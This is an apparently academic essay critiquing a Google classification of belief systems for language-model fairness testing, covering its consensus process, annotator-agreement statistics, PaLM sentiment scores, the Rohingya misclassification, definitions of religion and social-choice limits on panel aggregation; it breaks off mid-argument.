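Fischella and colleagues group belief systems by source of justification for several reasons. There are only a few sources, so the classification stays short, and a belief system nobody anticipated can still be placed. The categories do not depend on where people live or their race. The team also expects better text from language models, because a model that accounts for how a tradition justifies its claims is less likely to give the wrong justification, such as an argument from reason for something believers accept on testimony. They think such mistakes produce offensive or nonsensical text. This is plausible, but neither of their experiments tests it.

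The team also writes that grouping by justification keeps unjustified beliefs out. This supposed advantage is harder to accept, because somebody would have to decide which beliefs are unjustified, and people have long accused one another's religions of being so. Justification is also irrelevant to a fairness test, because a model can insult the followers of a poorly justified belief system as easily as anyone else.

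The categories fit individual claims better than whole belief systems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perception includes at least the five senses. Introspection is the capacity to inspect what is presently in one's own mind, which is how people know that they are thirsty or depressed. Testimony means coming to know something because someone said it, and the everyday examples include asking a neighbour for the time and reading a newspaper.

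Everybody uses all three. An atheist who learned about evolution from a textbook relied on testimony, and a Christian who describes feeling God's presence is appealing to experience. "Introspection" fits Buddhist meditation fairly well, because meditators examine their own minds, but it fits the doctrine of rebirth much less well. Previous lives are not among the mind's present contents, and many Buddhists accept the doctrine because the Buddha taught it.

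Fischella and colleagues acknowledge that belief systems generally draw on a spectrum of justifications, and that placing one in a category only "loosely indicates" a consensus that it relies mostly on that category's source of justification. They say the structure is probably an oversimplification and expect that no single set of belief terms will ever satisfy everyone. They also note that people read the same religious term differently, even within one religion. They considered Venn diagrams, which can show a belief system in two categories at once, but judged them too complicated for later uses.

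The three categories are therefore separate partly for convenience, and the classification makes most sense as a working convention. A few awkward placements are acceptable if the right people agreed to the classification and it works in practice.

### How close the process came to a Delphi study

The first of these conditions rests on the "mutual agreement" that the team reports. Comparing the process with a Delphi study shows how much of the evidence for that agreement is open to readers to check.

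*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) lists five typical features of the method, shown in the first five rows of the table. The other rows cover the consensus rule, the panel and the facilitator.

| Feature | Delphi procedure | Google process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymity | Panelists do not know who gave which answer | Community discussions; no anonymous answers reported |
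| Rounds | At least two | At least six versions; number of people consulted on each not reported |
| Questions | Standardised questionnaire, often with room for comments | Comments on drafts; no questionnaire reported |
| Ratings | Summarised for each item and round | None reported |
| Feedback | Group results, after which panelists may revise their answers | A new draft, after which people may object again |
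| Consensus rule | A threshold, ideally fixed in advance | "Mutual agreement", with no threshold given |
| Panel | Selection criteria and numbers | An internal committee and user groups, without numbers or selection criteria |
| Facilitator | Writes the questions and summarises the answers | The authors, who also wrote the drafts and chose the categories |

The process resembles a Delphi study mainly in its repetition. Niederberger and colleagues also describe a variant called group Delphi, in which experts meet in a workshop and openly defend their differing judgments. Google's process was closer to this variant, but the Google team reports neither the judgments nor how much they differed.

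The largest difference is that panelists in a Delphi study revise their answers between rounds, whereas at Google the authors revised the classification until they judged that people agreed. This avoids some of the pressure described earlier, because a Buddhist reviewer who disliked version 2.2 saw no group median to drift toward. However, open discussion can let talkative members dominate, which anonymity is supposed to prevent. Objections may also stop because the objectors are tired, outnumbered or no longer in the meeting, rather than because they are satisfied.

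Constant redrafting also makes it unclear what people agreed to. Reviewers of 2.0 approved of grouping by justification, but they had not seen the final labels. In the Delphi study for *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a 2024 checklist for reporting consensus studies, an item whose meaning changed in revision counted as new and went back to the panel. Every item also needed 80% or more of the votes in at least two rounds. Under those rules, "perception" could have returned only after passing two further votes.

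Facilitators can overrule a panel even when it votes. The ACCORD panel considered whether consensus studies should have to describe the role of patients and the public. Support was 87.5% in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third, so the item failed. The steering committee reinstated it by 11 votes to none and published the figures and its reasons, so readers have the information they need to dispute the decision. There may have been equally good reasons for restoring "perception", but there are no votes to compare that decision with.

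The missing information about participants matters more here than in many consensus studies. Fischella and colleagues write that "some Buddhists" found version 2.2 confusing, which could mean two colleagues from one school of Buddhism or twenty people from several countries. The ACCORD checklist calls for selection criteria, numbers, relevant demographic details and a statement of whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions. Niederberger and colleagues' guideline is less demanding. Only 38% of the panel in the Delphi study used to develop it considered it important to report the experts' demographics in each round, and the item was dropped. That may be reasonable in some medical studies, but readers of a study of belief systems need to know the panelists' own beliefs.

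ACCORD also calls for reporting the expertise of the people who direct the exercise. Google Research's profile *Erin MacMurray van Liemt* describes one of the three authors as a linguist who previously designed ontologies for Google's Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. That experience is very relevant to building a classification and may help explain the preference for a clean tree. It does not replace expertise in the study of religion, which other participants may or may not have supplied.

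The Google account documents its revisions better than many Delphi reports do. ACCORD calls for a list of the items that changed, with the time and reason for each change, and the version history comes close to this. It shows that the same revision pleased the Hindu user group and confused some Buddhists, which a final agreement figure, such as 85%, would not have shown.

### Do the categories help people to agree?

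Fischella and colleagues also ran an annotation study in which ten volunteers from an employee faith group and ten paid annotators labeled 120 terms related to belief. Participants agreed more on which of the three categories a term belonged to than on which belief system. The team concluded that the categories improve agreement and help resolve ambiguous terms.

For example, one annotator might assign "karma" to Hinduism and another to Buddhism. If both belief systems are in the same category, the annotators still agree about the category. That agreement could be useful to an engineer who only needs to know roughly what a term refers to.

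However, the disagreement would also disappear if the members of the shared category had been chosen at random. If each belief system belongs to only one category, two annotators who agree on the belief system must also agree on the category. Merging entries can then only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, so the increase alone is not evidence for these particular categories.

Chance has the same effect when people choose the categories separately. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that raw percentage agreement favours schemes with few categories. Two people who label at random among equally likely categories will agree half the time with two categories, a third of the time with three, and on only one term in 12 with 12 belief systems.

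The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a classification has 12 belief systems, four in each of three categories, and two annotators choose the same belief system for 72 of 120 terms, or 60%. Suppose also that when they disagree, the second annotator is equally likely to have chosen any of the other 11 belief systems. Three of those 11 are in the same category as the first annotator's choice, so the annotators would agree on the category in about 13 of their 48 disagreements. Agreement at the category level would therefore be about 85 terms, or 71%.

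The correction removes all of this improvement. The corrected figure is about 0.56 both for belief systems, (0.600 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.083), and for categories, (0.708 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333). The raw figure rose by 11 percentage points even though the categories were unrelated to which terms people confuse.

If 30 of the 48 disagreements are instead between belief systems in the same category, annotators agree on the category of 102 terms, or 85%, and the corrected figure rises to about 0.78. In this case, the categories do group the belief systems that annotators confuse. Fischella and colleagues' categories may well do this, but a higher average agreement does not show that they do, because agreement would be higher in both cases.

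This version of the correction assumes that annotators use every category equally often, which is unlikely for terms about religion. If 80% of the terms belonged under Testimony and 10% under each of the other two categories, two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 66% of terms (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). An observed agreement of 71% would then give a corrected value of only about 0.15. Other coefficients therefore estimate chance agreement from how often annotators used each category.

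Fleiss' kappa is based on the share of annotator pairs who agree on each term. If 15 of the 20 annotators place a term under Testimony and five under Perception, 115 of the 190 possible pairs agree, or about 61%. Kappa averages this share over all the terms and then corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes Krippendorff's alpha as a more flexible alternative because it also works when some annotators skip terms. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any such figure and warns that no thresholds for calling agreement "moderate" or "substantial" are universally accepted.

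The team could also test the categories more directly with the labels they already have. They could shuffle the belief systems into three arbitrary groups of the same sizes, recompute the agreement, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the real categories produced more agreement than nearly all the arbitrary ones, that would be some evidence in their favor. Doing this separately for the volunteers and the paid annotators would show whether the categories also help people who don't belong to a faith group.

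Even very high agreement would not show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can agree because they share a prejudice. If all 20 annotators think of Buddhists as people who look inward, they will agree on "Introspection" whether or not it describes how most Buddhists come to their beliefs.

### Can a category stand in for its members?

The second experiment examined whether fairness tests could save work by using the three categories instead of a longer list of belief systems. The team gave five prompts to PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and scored how positive its completions were for the categories and for the belief systems. They concluded that in some contexts the results for the categories also hold for the belief systems, so testing the categories may be enough.

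The scores are now of historical interest, because Google shut down the PaLM API, through which developers used the model, on 15 August 2024, although the notice exempted its cloud platform, Vertex AI. The shutdown came three weeks after the date on the preprint and two months before the paper by Fischella and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. The proposed shortcut does not depend on PaLM, so anyone could apply it to a current model.

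The published table contains counterexamples. "Perception", the category for atheists and agnostics, scored 0.07 on prompt 0 and 0.09 on prompt 4, but "atheist" and "agnostic" both scored below zero on both prompts. An engineer who tested only the category would have seen two mildly positive results and missed the negative results for two of the groups it was supposed to represent.

"Testimony" is no better as a substitute for two of its members, "christian" and "rohingya". If a category can replace a belief system in testing, prompts that produce more positive text about one should usually do the same for the other. Across the five prompts, the scores for "testimony" have a correlation of about −0.56 with those for "christian" and about −0.62 with those for "rohingya", so prompts that gave better results for the category tended to give worse ones for these groups. Five prompts are too few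 to establish that the relationship is negative, since a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But replacing a belief system with its category requires a reliably positive relationship, and these results are not evidence of one.

These mismatches are not very surprising. A language model learns from what people write about atheists, and people rarely call atheists "perception practitioners". The model is more likely to associate "perception" with eyesight or public opinion, and "testimony" with courtrooms. The categories may describe how people justify their beliefs and still be useless in a prompt, because the model's training data did not include the classification that connects them with their members.

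Results may still carry over "in some contexts", since some belief systems may score like the rest of their category on some prompts. But a tester would need to know which ones in advance, and the only way to find out is to test the belief systems themselves, which is the work the categories were meant to avoid. The categories would save only 135 scores, since five prompts need 15 scores for three categories and 150 for 30 belief systems.

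Overlooking atheists and agnostics is also a problem because the newer models that Israelsen and colleagues tested disfavoured both groups on average. The task was different, so this does not confirm the PaLM scores, but a tester in 2026 who relied on "Perception" could overlook a group that models treat less favourably.

### An ethnic group listed as a sect

The entry for "Rohingya" has a more basic problem than its score, because Fischella and colleagues treat it as a sect of Islam when the Rohingya are an ethnic group from Rakhine State in Myanmar. Most are Muslims, usually Sunni, and a minority are Hindus or Christians. The team's second rule prohibits basing a classification on this kind of correlation between religion and ethnicity. The entry also overlaps with Sunni Islam and misdescribes Rohingya who are not Muslim.

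The Rohingya are worth including in fairness tests because more than 740,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape mass violence, and a model trained on text about them could easily repeat hostile claims. But a test should record them as an ethnic group, or as a group targeted for both ethnicity and religion. Otherwise a tester may take a negative score as evidence of how the model treats a branch of Islam. The score may not indicate hostility at all, because an accurate and sympathetic sentence about the persecution of the Rohingya contains very negative words.

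A Delphi questionnaire might have caught this error if it had asked panelists to rate each entry separately, since an entry is harder to overlook when it has its own question. But at least one panelist would still have needed to know who the Rohingya are. Otherwise, the panel could have unanimously approved the incorrect entry. Anyone can correct this error without a panel by looking up the Rohingya, but no reference book settles whether Catholics and Protestants should have separate entries.

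## Whether there is a correct classification for a panel to find

A panel's agreement can settle a classification only if there is a correct answer for the panel to find or a convention it is entitled to set. What the agreement shows depends on the kind of question the panel is answering.

### Three kinds of target

Some questions, like Brown's about the world's population in 2000, have an answer that people can check later. Until someone checks, the panel's agreement is evidence, and its strength depends on how well similar panels have done on similar questions.

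Other questions get an answer when enough people adopt one. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Astronomers learned nothing new about Pluto from the vote. The definition spread because publishers and teachers used it, and the planetary scientists who still call Pluto a planet can reject it without being wrong about any fact. A panel can propose a convention in the same way, but its agreement shows only that the panelists would accept it.

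A classification can also depend on words whose meaning people dispute. Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians because they follow Jesus Christ, but many evangelicals disagree because Latter-day Saints reject the traditional doctrine of the Trinity. Census data cannot settle this dispute. If a panel votes to put Latter-day Saints under "Christian", the vote shows how the panelists use the word, or that they were willing to set the dispute aside, as the spiritual-care panel did when it agreed on limits for AI despite disagreeing about theology. People who use the word differently have no reason to change unless the panel's arguments persuade them.

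Researchers sometimes treat expert agreement as the truth because they have nothing better to measure against. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines which common measures best capture how hard code is to understand. Five professional software engineers ranked eight short pieces of Java code from easiest to hardest over three Delphi rounds, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The study then used the average of their final rankings as the "ground truth" for judging 14 measures taken from 44 students.

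The idea of a correct ranking is defensible because Arvan and colleagues define it as the one that software engineers in general would give, with the five experts' ranking as an approximation. Asking a few hundred engineers would test that approximation. The experts' ranking also has a little outside support, because it matched the time students needed to answer questions about a program's output better than it matched any other measure. But with 14 measures and only eight pieces of code, at least one measure was likely to match fairly well by chance.

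The average still hides some disagreement. Two engineers ranked snippet 4 as easier than snippet 5, two ranked it as harder, and one called them equal. The average makes them equal, although only one of the five engineers did. Arvan and colleagues report that the number of pairs on which engineers contradicted each other fell from 13 of 28 to four, but the published rankings contain five such pairs, including this one.

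A belief classification could copy the design by aiming for the grouping that most followers of each tradition would give. The result could then be checked, but a survey of followers would be a better method than a panel. The survey might also find that a clear majority of Latter-day Saints favor one grouping and a clear majority of evangelicals favor a conflicting one. Both groups have a stake in the answer, unlike software engineers comparing snippet 4 with snippet 5.

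### The case against a single correct list

A list of belief systems needs a rule for what to include, and scholars have never agreed on one for religions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes how the list changes with the definition. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. In 1966 Melford Spiro used a definition of this type and concluded that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion. The sociologist Émile Durkheim looked instead at whether a set of practices unites people in a moral community, and even nationalism can qualify under that kind of definition. Some scholars prefer a checklist, requiring for example any three of five typical features, but someone still has to choose the features and the threshold.

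In *Imagining Religion* (1982), the historian of religions Jonathan Z. Smith called religion "solely the creation of the scholar's study". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that scholars always choose which similarities to compare, and that a concept they invent can still pick out something real. Readers have often taken him to deny that religions exist, but he criticised colleagues for failing to defend a general category of religion.

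Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a scholar of Islam and comparative religion, went further in *The Meaning and End of Religion* (1962) and recommended giving up the noun "religion". He argued that many cultures had a word for pious people but none for a system of beliefs and practices that a person could belong to. He thought that history contains religious people but no separate things called religions. If he was right, a panel that counts religions is counting abstractions. A fairness test can still work in that case, because it ultimately concerns how a model treats people.

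In an earlier essay, *Comparative Religion* (1959), Wilfred Cantwell Smith proposed a rule that seems well suited to community panels: a statement about what a faith means is valid only if its believers can accept it. He did not think their acceptance was enough to make it true, since a writer can flatter them, and he allowed that outsiders may know more about a religion's history. The rule protects communities from labels they find alien, but it doesn't settle cases where two communities claim the same word. For example, Latter-day Saints can accept the statement that they are Christians, but many Baptists cannot, and the statement concerns the faith of both.

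In *The Construction of Religion as an Anthropological Category*, the anthropologist Talal Asad (1993) argued that "there cannot be a universal definition of religion", because what belongs to religion differs from one period to another and every definition is the product of a particular history. The idea that religion is separate from political power, for example, comes from Europe after the Reformation. Scholars who take that separation for granted describe Muslim traditions as a mixture of religion and politics, and Asad thought this description was bound to mislead them.

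Asad's main target was Clifford Geertz, who had defined religion as a system of symbols that gives people lasting moods and motivations. Asad replied that symbols do not do this alone. He pointed out that St Augustine thought laws, punishments and other forms of discipline prepared people to accept religious truth. He also considered it a modern idea that people cannot live religiously unless they can put what they know into words. This counts against Google's grouping by justification, which puts reasons for believing at the centre of every tradition.

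Tomoko Masuzawa's *The Invention of World Religions* (2005) traces the origins of the familiar list of major religions. Europeans had long sorted humanity into Christians, Jews, Muslims and everyone else. In the nineteenth century, scholars began to replace this scheme with a longer list of "world religions", partly influenced by theories that grouped peoples by language family. Masuzawa argues that the new list sounded pluralist but preserved Europe's belief in its own universal standing. Most scholars on a Delphi panel would have learned some version of this list as students, so their agreement on it would be weak evidence that it is right.

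#### Disputes that a vote cannot close

People keep arguing about who is a Christian partly because of bad definitions and colonial history, but *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, offers another explanation, with the Christian tradition as one of its examples. It discusses concepts that grant a standing people value. What such a concept describes has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently, and it can change with circumstances. All sides trace their use of the concept to an original example they respect, and each side knows that others reject its use. Gallie thought people could argue about such a concept indefinitely, and with good reasons, without any general principle to decide between them.

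"Christian" fits this description well. Latter-day Saints and evangelicals both look back to Jesus and the first Christians, but evangelicals give more weight to the doctrine of the Trinity. Each side thinks it follows the same example more faithfully than the other does, so one objection to Gallie, that the two sides may be using one word for different concepts, seems wrong here.

Some decisions in a belief classification are only about how much detail the list needs, and a convention can settle them. For example, two people can disagree about whether Catholics and Protestants need separate entries while agreeing on every fact about both groups and on the meaning of "Christian". But deciding whether to put Latter-day Saints under "Christian" grants or denies them a status, so a convention will look like taking sides. Testers can often avoid the question by giving Latter-day Saints their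 own entry and no higher category.

#### Categories that change people

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike electrons, react to being classified. People who learn how experts describe them may change their behaviour, and the experts then have to revise the description. Hacking called this a looping effect (*The Looping Effects of Human Kinds*, 1995). One of his main cases was multiple personality, where patients showed many more personalities as the diagnosis spread.

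Something similar happens with religions. Wilfred Cantwell Smith noted that a century of Western writing on Eastern religions had influenced how those religions developed. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* gives a more practical example. India reserves some caste-based benefits for Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so some Christians from disadvantaged castes may record themselves as Hindu on official forms. This is a mild case, because it may change only what people write down.

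A category that outsiders got wrong can therefore become accurate once people adopt it, and a good category can go out of date. A word list in a fairness test will rarely have that much influence, but Google's team hoped that society at large would use theirs.

### Useful categories that are not true

Defenders of panels can concede that there is no true list but argue that testers do not need one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition that someone lays down for a purpose cannot be false, but it can be useless. Its example is a definition of religion as "ice-skating while singing", which would suit almost no purpose. The encyclopedia also responds to historians who say that ancient Rome had no religion, though they do not deny that Romans built temples and sacrificed to gods. It says that people can belong to a kinship system without having a word for it, and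 the same could be true of a religion.

Pew Research Center's global estimates are probably the best example of imperfect but useful categories. Pew sorted the world's population into eight groups in 2012. Its 2025 report uses seven: Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Jews, other religions and the religiously unaffiliated. The report covers 201 countries and territories, draws on more than 2,700 sources and classifies people mainly by what they call themselves, regardless of what they believe or practise. Comparing countries such as Nigeria and Vietnam requires some scheme of this kind.

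The 2025 report also revised Pew's earlier estimates for 2010. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) explain the changes in *Why we revised our estimates for 2010*.

| Share of population in 2010 | Earlier estimate | 2025 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffiliated, world | 16% | 23% |
| Unaffiliated, China | 52% | 87% |
| Buddhist, world | 7% | 5% |
| Folk religions, world | 6% | No separate estimate |
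| Other religions, world | 1% | 2% |

On these rounded figures, folk and other religions together fell by five points and Buddhists by two, which matches the seven-point rise in the unaffiliated. Most of this change came from China. The earlier estimate combined questions about identity, belief and practice, and counted anyone who believed in "Buddhism or Buddha" as Buddhist. The new one uses only a question about religious identity, usually with the word *zongjiao*, which people in China associate with organised religion. Someone who makes offerings to several gods but claims no *zongjiao* now counts as unaffiliated.

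Pew's revision for Nigeria corrected an inaccurate estimate. Pew had relied on a 2008 survey that turned out to be an outlier, with too few Muslims compared with the surveys before and after it. Using a better survey, Pew changed its 2010 estimate from more Christians than Muslims to a Muslim majority. For China, by contrast, neither 52% nor 87% has to be a mistake, because the two figures measure different things.

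Hackett and colleagues chose the new question for China because it matches the one used elsewhere and gives steadier results over time. They also stopped adjusting for people whom surveys may miss, such as Christians in China and India, because nobody knows how large those undercounts are or whether they are growing. Both choices make sense for measuring change between 2010 and 2020, but questions about practice would be better for estimating how many people in China venerate gods or ancestors. So one convention can be better than another without being truer, but only relative to a stated purpose.

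Fairness tests depend on a purpose in the same way. Ferrario, Porello and colleagues, in *Taming the Sea of Errors*, argue that people can call something biased only relative to some standard, and they list badly chosen classes as one source of bias. A panel asked for "the right classification of beliefs" without a stated purpose has no standard to apply.

This reply preserves a weaker version of the second assumption. A panel can recommend a convention, and testers have a reason to adopt it if it works. The communities being classified have less reason to accept it, because a list can work well for engineers while its labels offend the people they describe. Usefulness alone doesn't entitle the panel to choose those labels.

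#### Worldviews instead of religions

In *From Religious Studies to Worldview Studies* (2020) and related work, Ann Taves, a scholar of religion, suggests avoiding the argument over what counts as a religion by studying worldviews, of which religions are one kind. Researchers can compare people's answers to a few large questions: what exists, where it comes from, how people can know, what is good and what people should do. Secular humanists and Theravada Buddhists both have answers, so researchers can compare them without first deciding whether either group is religious. Google's classification uses only one of these questions, how people can know.

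Taves's questions are more useful for deciding what to include than for deciding how to divide it. Two Catholics may answer them differently, while a Catholic and a Lutheran may answer them almost identically. Asad's objection also applies here, since many people follow a tradition without having worked out answers to such questions. And a fairness test needs names that people use, such as "Catholic". The questions would help a panel more with describing the entries on its list than with choosing them.

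### Hard cases

#### Judaism

"Jewish" can refer to a faith or a people. Israel's population register counts someone as Jewish if their mother was Jewish or the authorities recognise their conversion. Pew Research Center relies on self-description in most countries but uses this register for Israel. It acknowledges that the two do not match, since the register includes some people who do not consider themselves Jewish by religion and leaves out some who do.

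No grouping by belief can capture both meanings, which supports the critics. But fairness testers, unlike demographers, can use overlapping categories without harm. Pew has to put each person in exactly one category so that the shares add up to 100%, while a tester can write separate prompts about "a Jew", "an Orthodox Jew" and "a Jewish atheist".

#### Hinduism

*The Critique of 'Hinduism'* examines the argument that Hinduism is several religions. The Indologist Heinrich von Stietencron held that traditions such as Vaishnavism and Shaivism, devoted mainly to the gods Vishnu and Shiva, differ from each other at least as fundamentally as Judaism, Christianity and Islam do. Each has its own scriptures, theology and saints. He added that "Hindu" was originally a Persian word for Indians in general, which Europeans mistook for the name of a religion.

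*The Critique of 'Hinduism'* objects that this argument models religion on Christianity by treating shared doctrine and scripture as what defines a religion. Stietencron also cannot say who decides when a difference is large enough to separate two religions. The chapter allows that treating these traditions as separate may sometimes be appropriate, and denies only that they "really" are separate. It does not conclude that Hinduism is really one religion.

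A panel that voted on the number of Hindu religions would therefore have no correct number to find, but it could still notice uneven treatment. Israelsen and colleagues gave Christians three entries and Hindus one. That may be sensible, since many people call themselves simply Hindu, but the list needs a reason to divide Christians by doctrine and not Hindus.

#### Agnosticism

Agnostics say they do not know whether a god exists, but they can differ in most of their outlook. An agnostic may attend synagogue every week or have no interest in religion. Pew Research Center counts people who call themselves agnostic as unaffiliated, along with atheists and people who hold religious beliefs but claim no religion. Google's classification also groups agnostics with atheists. Either grouping is acceptable for some purposes if testers still use a separate prompt for "agnostic". Testers who use only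 "unaffiliated" will learn little about how a model treats agnostics, because that label also covers Chinese villagers who make offerings to gods.

#### People who hold two traditions

Pew Research Center's 2012 report *The Global Religious Landscape* notes that many committed Christians and Muslims in sub-Saharan Africa also follow elements of African traditional religions. Chinese traditions also overlap and do not emphasise exclusive membership. A form that allows only one answer hides this overlap, but census offices could allow two.

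In fairness tests, a less obvious version of the problem can lie in the prompt. The wording of Israelsen and colleagues' conversion prompt suggests that taking up a second religion means leaving the first, which fits a Catholic drawn to Islam much better than a Buddhist drawn to Daoist rituals. Adding entries to the list would not fix this, and a panel that rated only the entries could agree on all of them without noticing it.

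#### Indigenous practices under one label

The 2012 report counted about 405 million "folk religionists", including followers of African traditional religions, Chinese folk religions, Native American religions and Australian Aboriginal religions. According to Pew Research Center, these faiths are closely tied to a particular people and often lack formal creeds or sacred texts. Describing them by this lack compares them with Christianity, which has both. About 73% lived in China, so a global average for the group would mostly describe believers there.

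The 2025 report puts them under "other religions" with Sikhs, Jains, Daoists and Wiccans. This grouping can be judged against a purpose, and it failed when Pew Research Center used it to calculate how often people leave their childhood religion. The global result for "other religions" varied widely with the countries included, and Pew did not report it. In India the category is mostly Sikhs and Jains, and roughly nine in ten people raised in it had stayed. In Taiwan it includes many Daoists, and about half of the people raised as Daoists no longer identified as Daoist. A fairness score for "Indigenous religions" could vary just as much with the peoples the testers named.

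Chatbots have used the same broad labels. Stanford University's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* describes a 2025 study in which four older systems, including GPT-4, divided Western philosophies into types such as "individualist" and "rationalist" but grouped others as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". If researchers ask a model to draft their list of belief systems, the draft may contain this imbalance before any panelist rates an entry.

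## Why agreement on each item can fail to give a coherent classification

Even if a panel only recommends a convention, testers must be able to use it. The third assumption was that agreements on single items fit together into one classification. A belief classification with a single layer of grouping categories is a partition, meaning that it puts every belief system in exactly one group. So if A belongs with B, and B belongs with C, then A must also belong with C.

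Buddhism can resemble Hinduism in one way and secular humanism in another, while Hinduism and secular humanism have little in common. A panel that rates pairs one at a time can therefore agree to group Buddhism with each of the other two but not to group those two together, even if each panelist's own answers are consistent. A partition puts each belief system in exactly one group, so it can't match all of these ratings.

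### Three experts and three belief systems

Suppose a historian groups Buddhism with Hinduism only, because both began in India and share ideas such as karma. A theologian groups Buddhism with secular humanism only, because neither depends on a creator god. A chaplain groups all three, because she thinks each leaves the final judgement about what to believe to the individual. (Fischella and colleagues give much the same reason for placing Hinduism under Introspection.)

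| Same group? | Historian | Theologian | Chaplain | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhism and Hinduism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buddhism and secular humanism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinduism and secular humanism | No | No | Yes | No |

Two-thirds of the panel accept each of the first two pairings and two-thirds reject the third, so no partition can satisfy all three majorities. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, use the same pattern of opinions to show that majority voting on pairs may not produce a partition. The conflict arises even though no expert has made a mistake, because the two majorities in favour of joining have only the chaplain in common.

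### Higher thresholds and longer chains

A stricter consensus rule makes the contradiction harder to produce, but it can still happen with more belief systems. Take a chain of k pairs, in which A belongs with B, B with C, and so on, and suppose that a share q of the panel accepts each pair. Up to 1 − q of the panel then rejects any given pair. If different panelists reject each pair, a share k(1 − q) rejects one pair somewhere in the chain, and these panelists can all keep the two ends apart. Everyone else accepts the whole chain and so has to put the ends together. Agreement that the ends belong together can therefore fall to

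1 − k(1 − q)

or to zero, if this is negative. The panel flatly contradicts itself if the share that keeps the ends apart also reaches the threshold. That requires k(1 − q) ≥ q, which rearranges to q ≤ k/(k + 1).

At 80%, four links are enough to produce the contradiction, so it can arise with only five belief systems. Suppose 20 panelists form five blocs of four and classify five Christian traditions as follows.

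| Bloc | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Orthodox / Catholic, Anglican, Lutheran, Pentecostal |
| 2 | Orthodox, Catholic / Anglican, Lutheran, Pentecostal |
| 3 | Orthodox, Catholic, Anglican / Lutheran, Pentecostal |
| 4 | Orthodox, Catholic, Anglican, Lutheran / Pentecostal |
| 5 | Orthodox, Catholic, Anglican, Lutheran, Pentecostal |

These are ordinary opinions. Bloc 1, for example, divides Christians at the schism between Rome and Constantinople, and bloc 2 at the Reformation. Only one bloc separates any given neighbouring pair, so 16 of the 20 panelists (80%) support each of these pairings: Orthodox with Catholics, Catholics with Anglicans, Anglicans with Lutherans, and Lutherans with Pentecostals. But only bloc 5 puts Orthodox with Pentecostals, so 80% also agree that those two belong apart.

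| Agreement required | Belief systems needed for a contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 3 |
| 70% or 75% | 4 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove a general result that gives the same limit. It concerns sets of statements that are contradictory as a whole but become consistent if any one statement is dropped. If the largest such set has z statements, using the same threshold for every statement guarantees consistency only if that threshold is above 1 − 1/z. For five belief systems, the largest set is the four links plus the statement that the ends belong apart, so z is 5 and the threshold must be above 80%. For the 14 groups that Israelsen and colleagues used, the threshold must be above 13/14, or about 93%, so at least 19 members of a 20-person panel have to agree on each item.

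A milder failure can occur with only three belief systems, A, B and C. If 80% of panellists put A and B in the same class, and 80% put B and C in the same class, as few as 60% may put A and C together. If consensus requires 80%, the facilitator then reports no consensus on pairing A with C, even though that pairing follows from the two agreed ones. Dietrich and List show that when statements are connected in this way, only requiring unanimity guarantees that a panel accepts everything its agreed statements imply.

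These are worst cases. If the same four panelists reject every link in the chain, the other 16 accept all of it and no contradiction arises. Contradictions can arise when different panelists object to different pairs. A table of agreement percentages doesn't show whether the same people dissented each time, so the facilitator has to compare individual panelists' answers.

### What the theorems rule out

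Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' opinions, mostly rules out solving the problem by counting the same ratings differently.

Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, looked for rules that always turn the panelists' partitions into one partition. Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010), in *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, set out the three conditions:

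- If every panelist puts two items together, the result does too.
- If every panelist keeps two items apart, the result does too.
- Whether two items end up together depends only on what panelists think about those two items.

With three or more items, only one type of rule meets these conditions for every possible combination of partitions. It fixes a set of panelists in advance and groups two items together exactly when everyone in that set does. If the set contains one person, that person alone decides the classification. If the rule treats all panelists equally, the set has to include everyone, so each panelist can veto any grouping.

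This rules out majority voting and every other threshold short of unanimity. Letting any one expert veto a grouping gives a coherent classification, but not a very useful one. At least one person objects to each pair, so the three experts are left with three separate belief systems, and the 20 panelists with five separate Christian traditions.

Kasher and Rubinstein restate this theorem without the second condition. Their remaining conditions aren't quite enough, because a rule that always puts everything in one group also satisfies them. Dimitrov and colleagues show that this rule is the only exception.

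The third condition, usually called independence, is the main reason the classification can be incoherent. An ordinary Delphi study satisfies it automatically, because the facilitator decides whether panelists agree on an item by counting only the ratings of that item.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, reach a related result for statements of any kind. In one of their examples, a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only the contract, another accepts only the breach, and a third accepts both. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects liability. The three experts would give the same answers if the facilitator asked whether Buddhism belongs with Hinduism, whether it belongs with secular humanism, and whether all three belong together.

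Their theorem covers any list of questions that includes two separate statements, the combined statement that both are true, and its denial. It says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individually rational answers.
- It treats all panelists equally.
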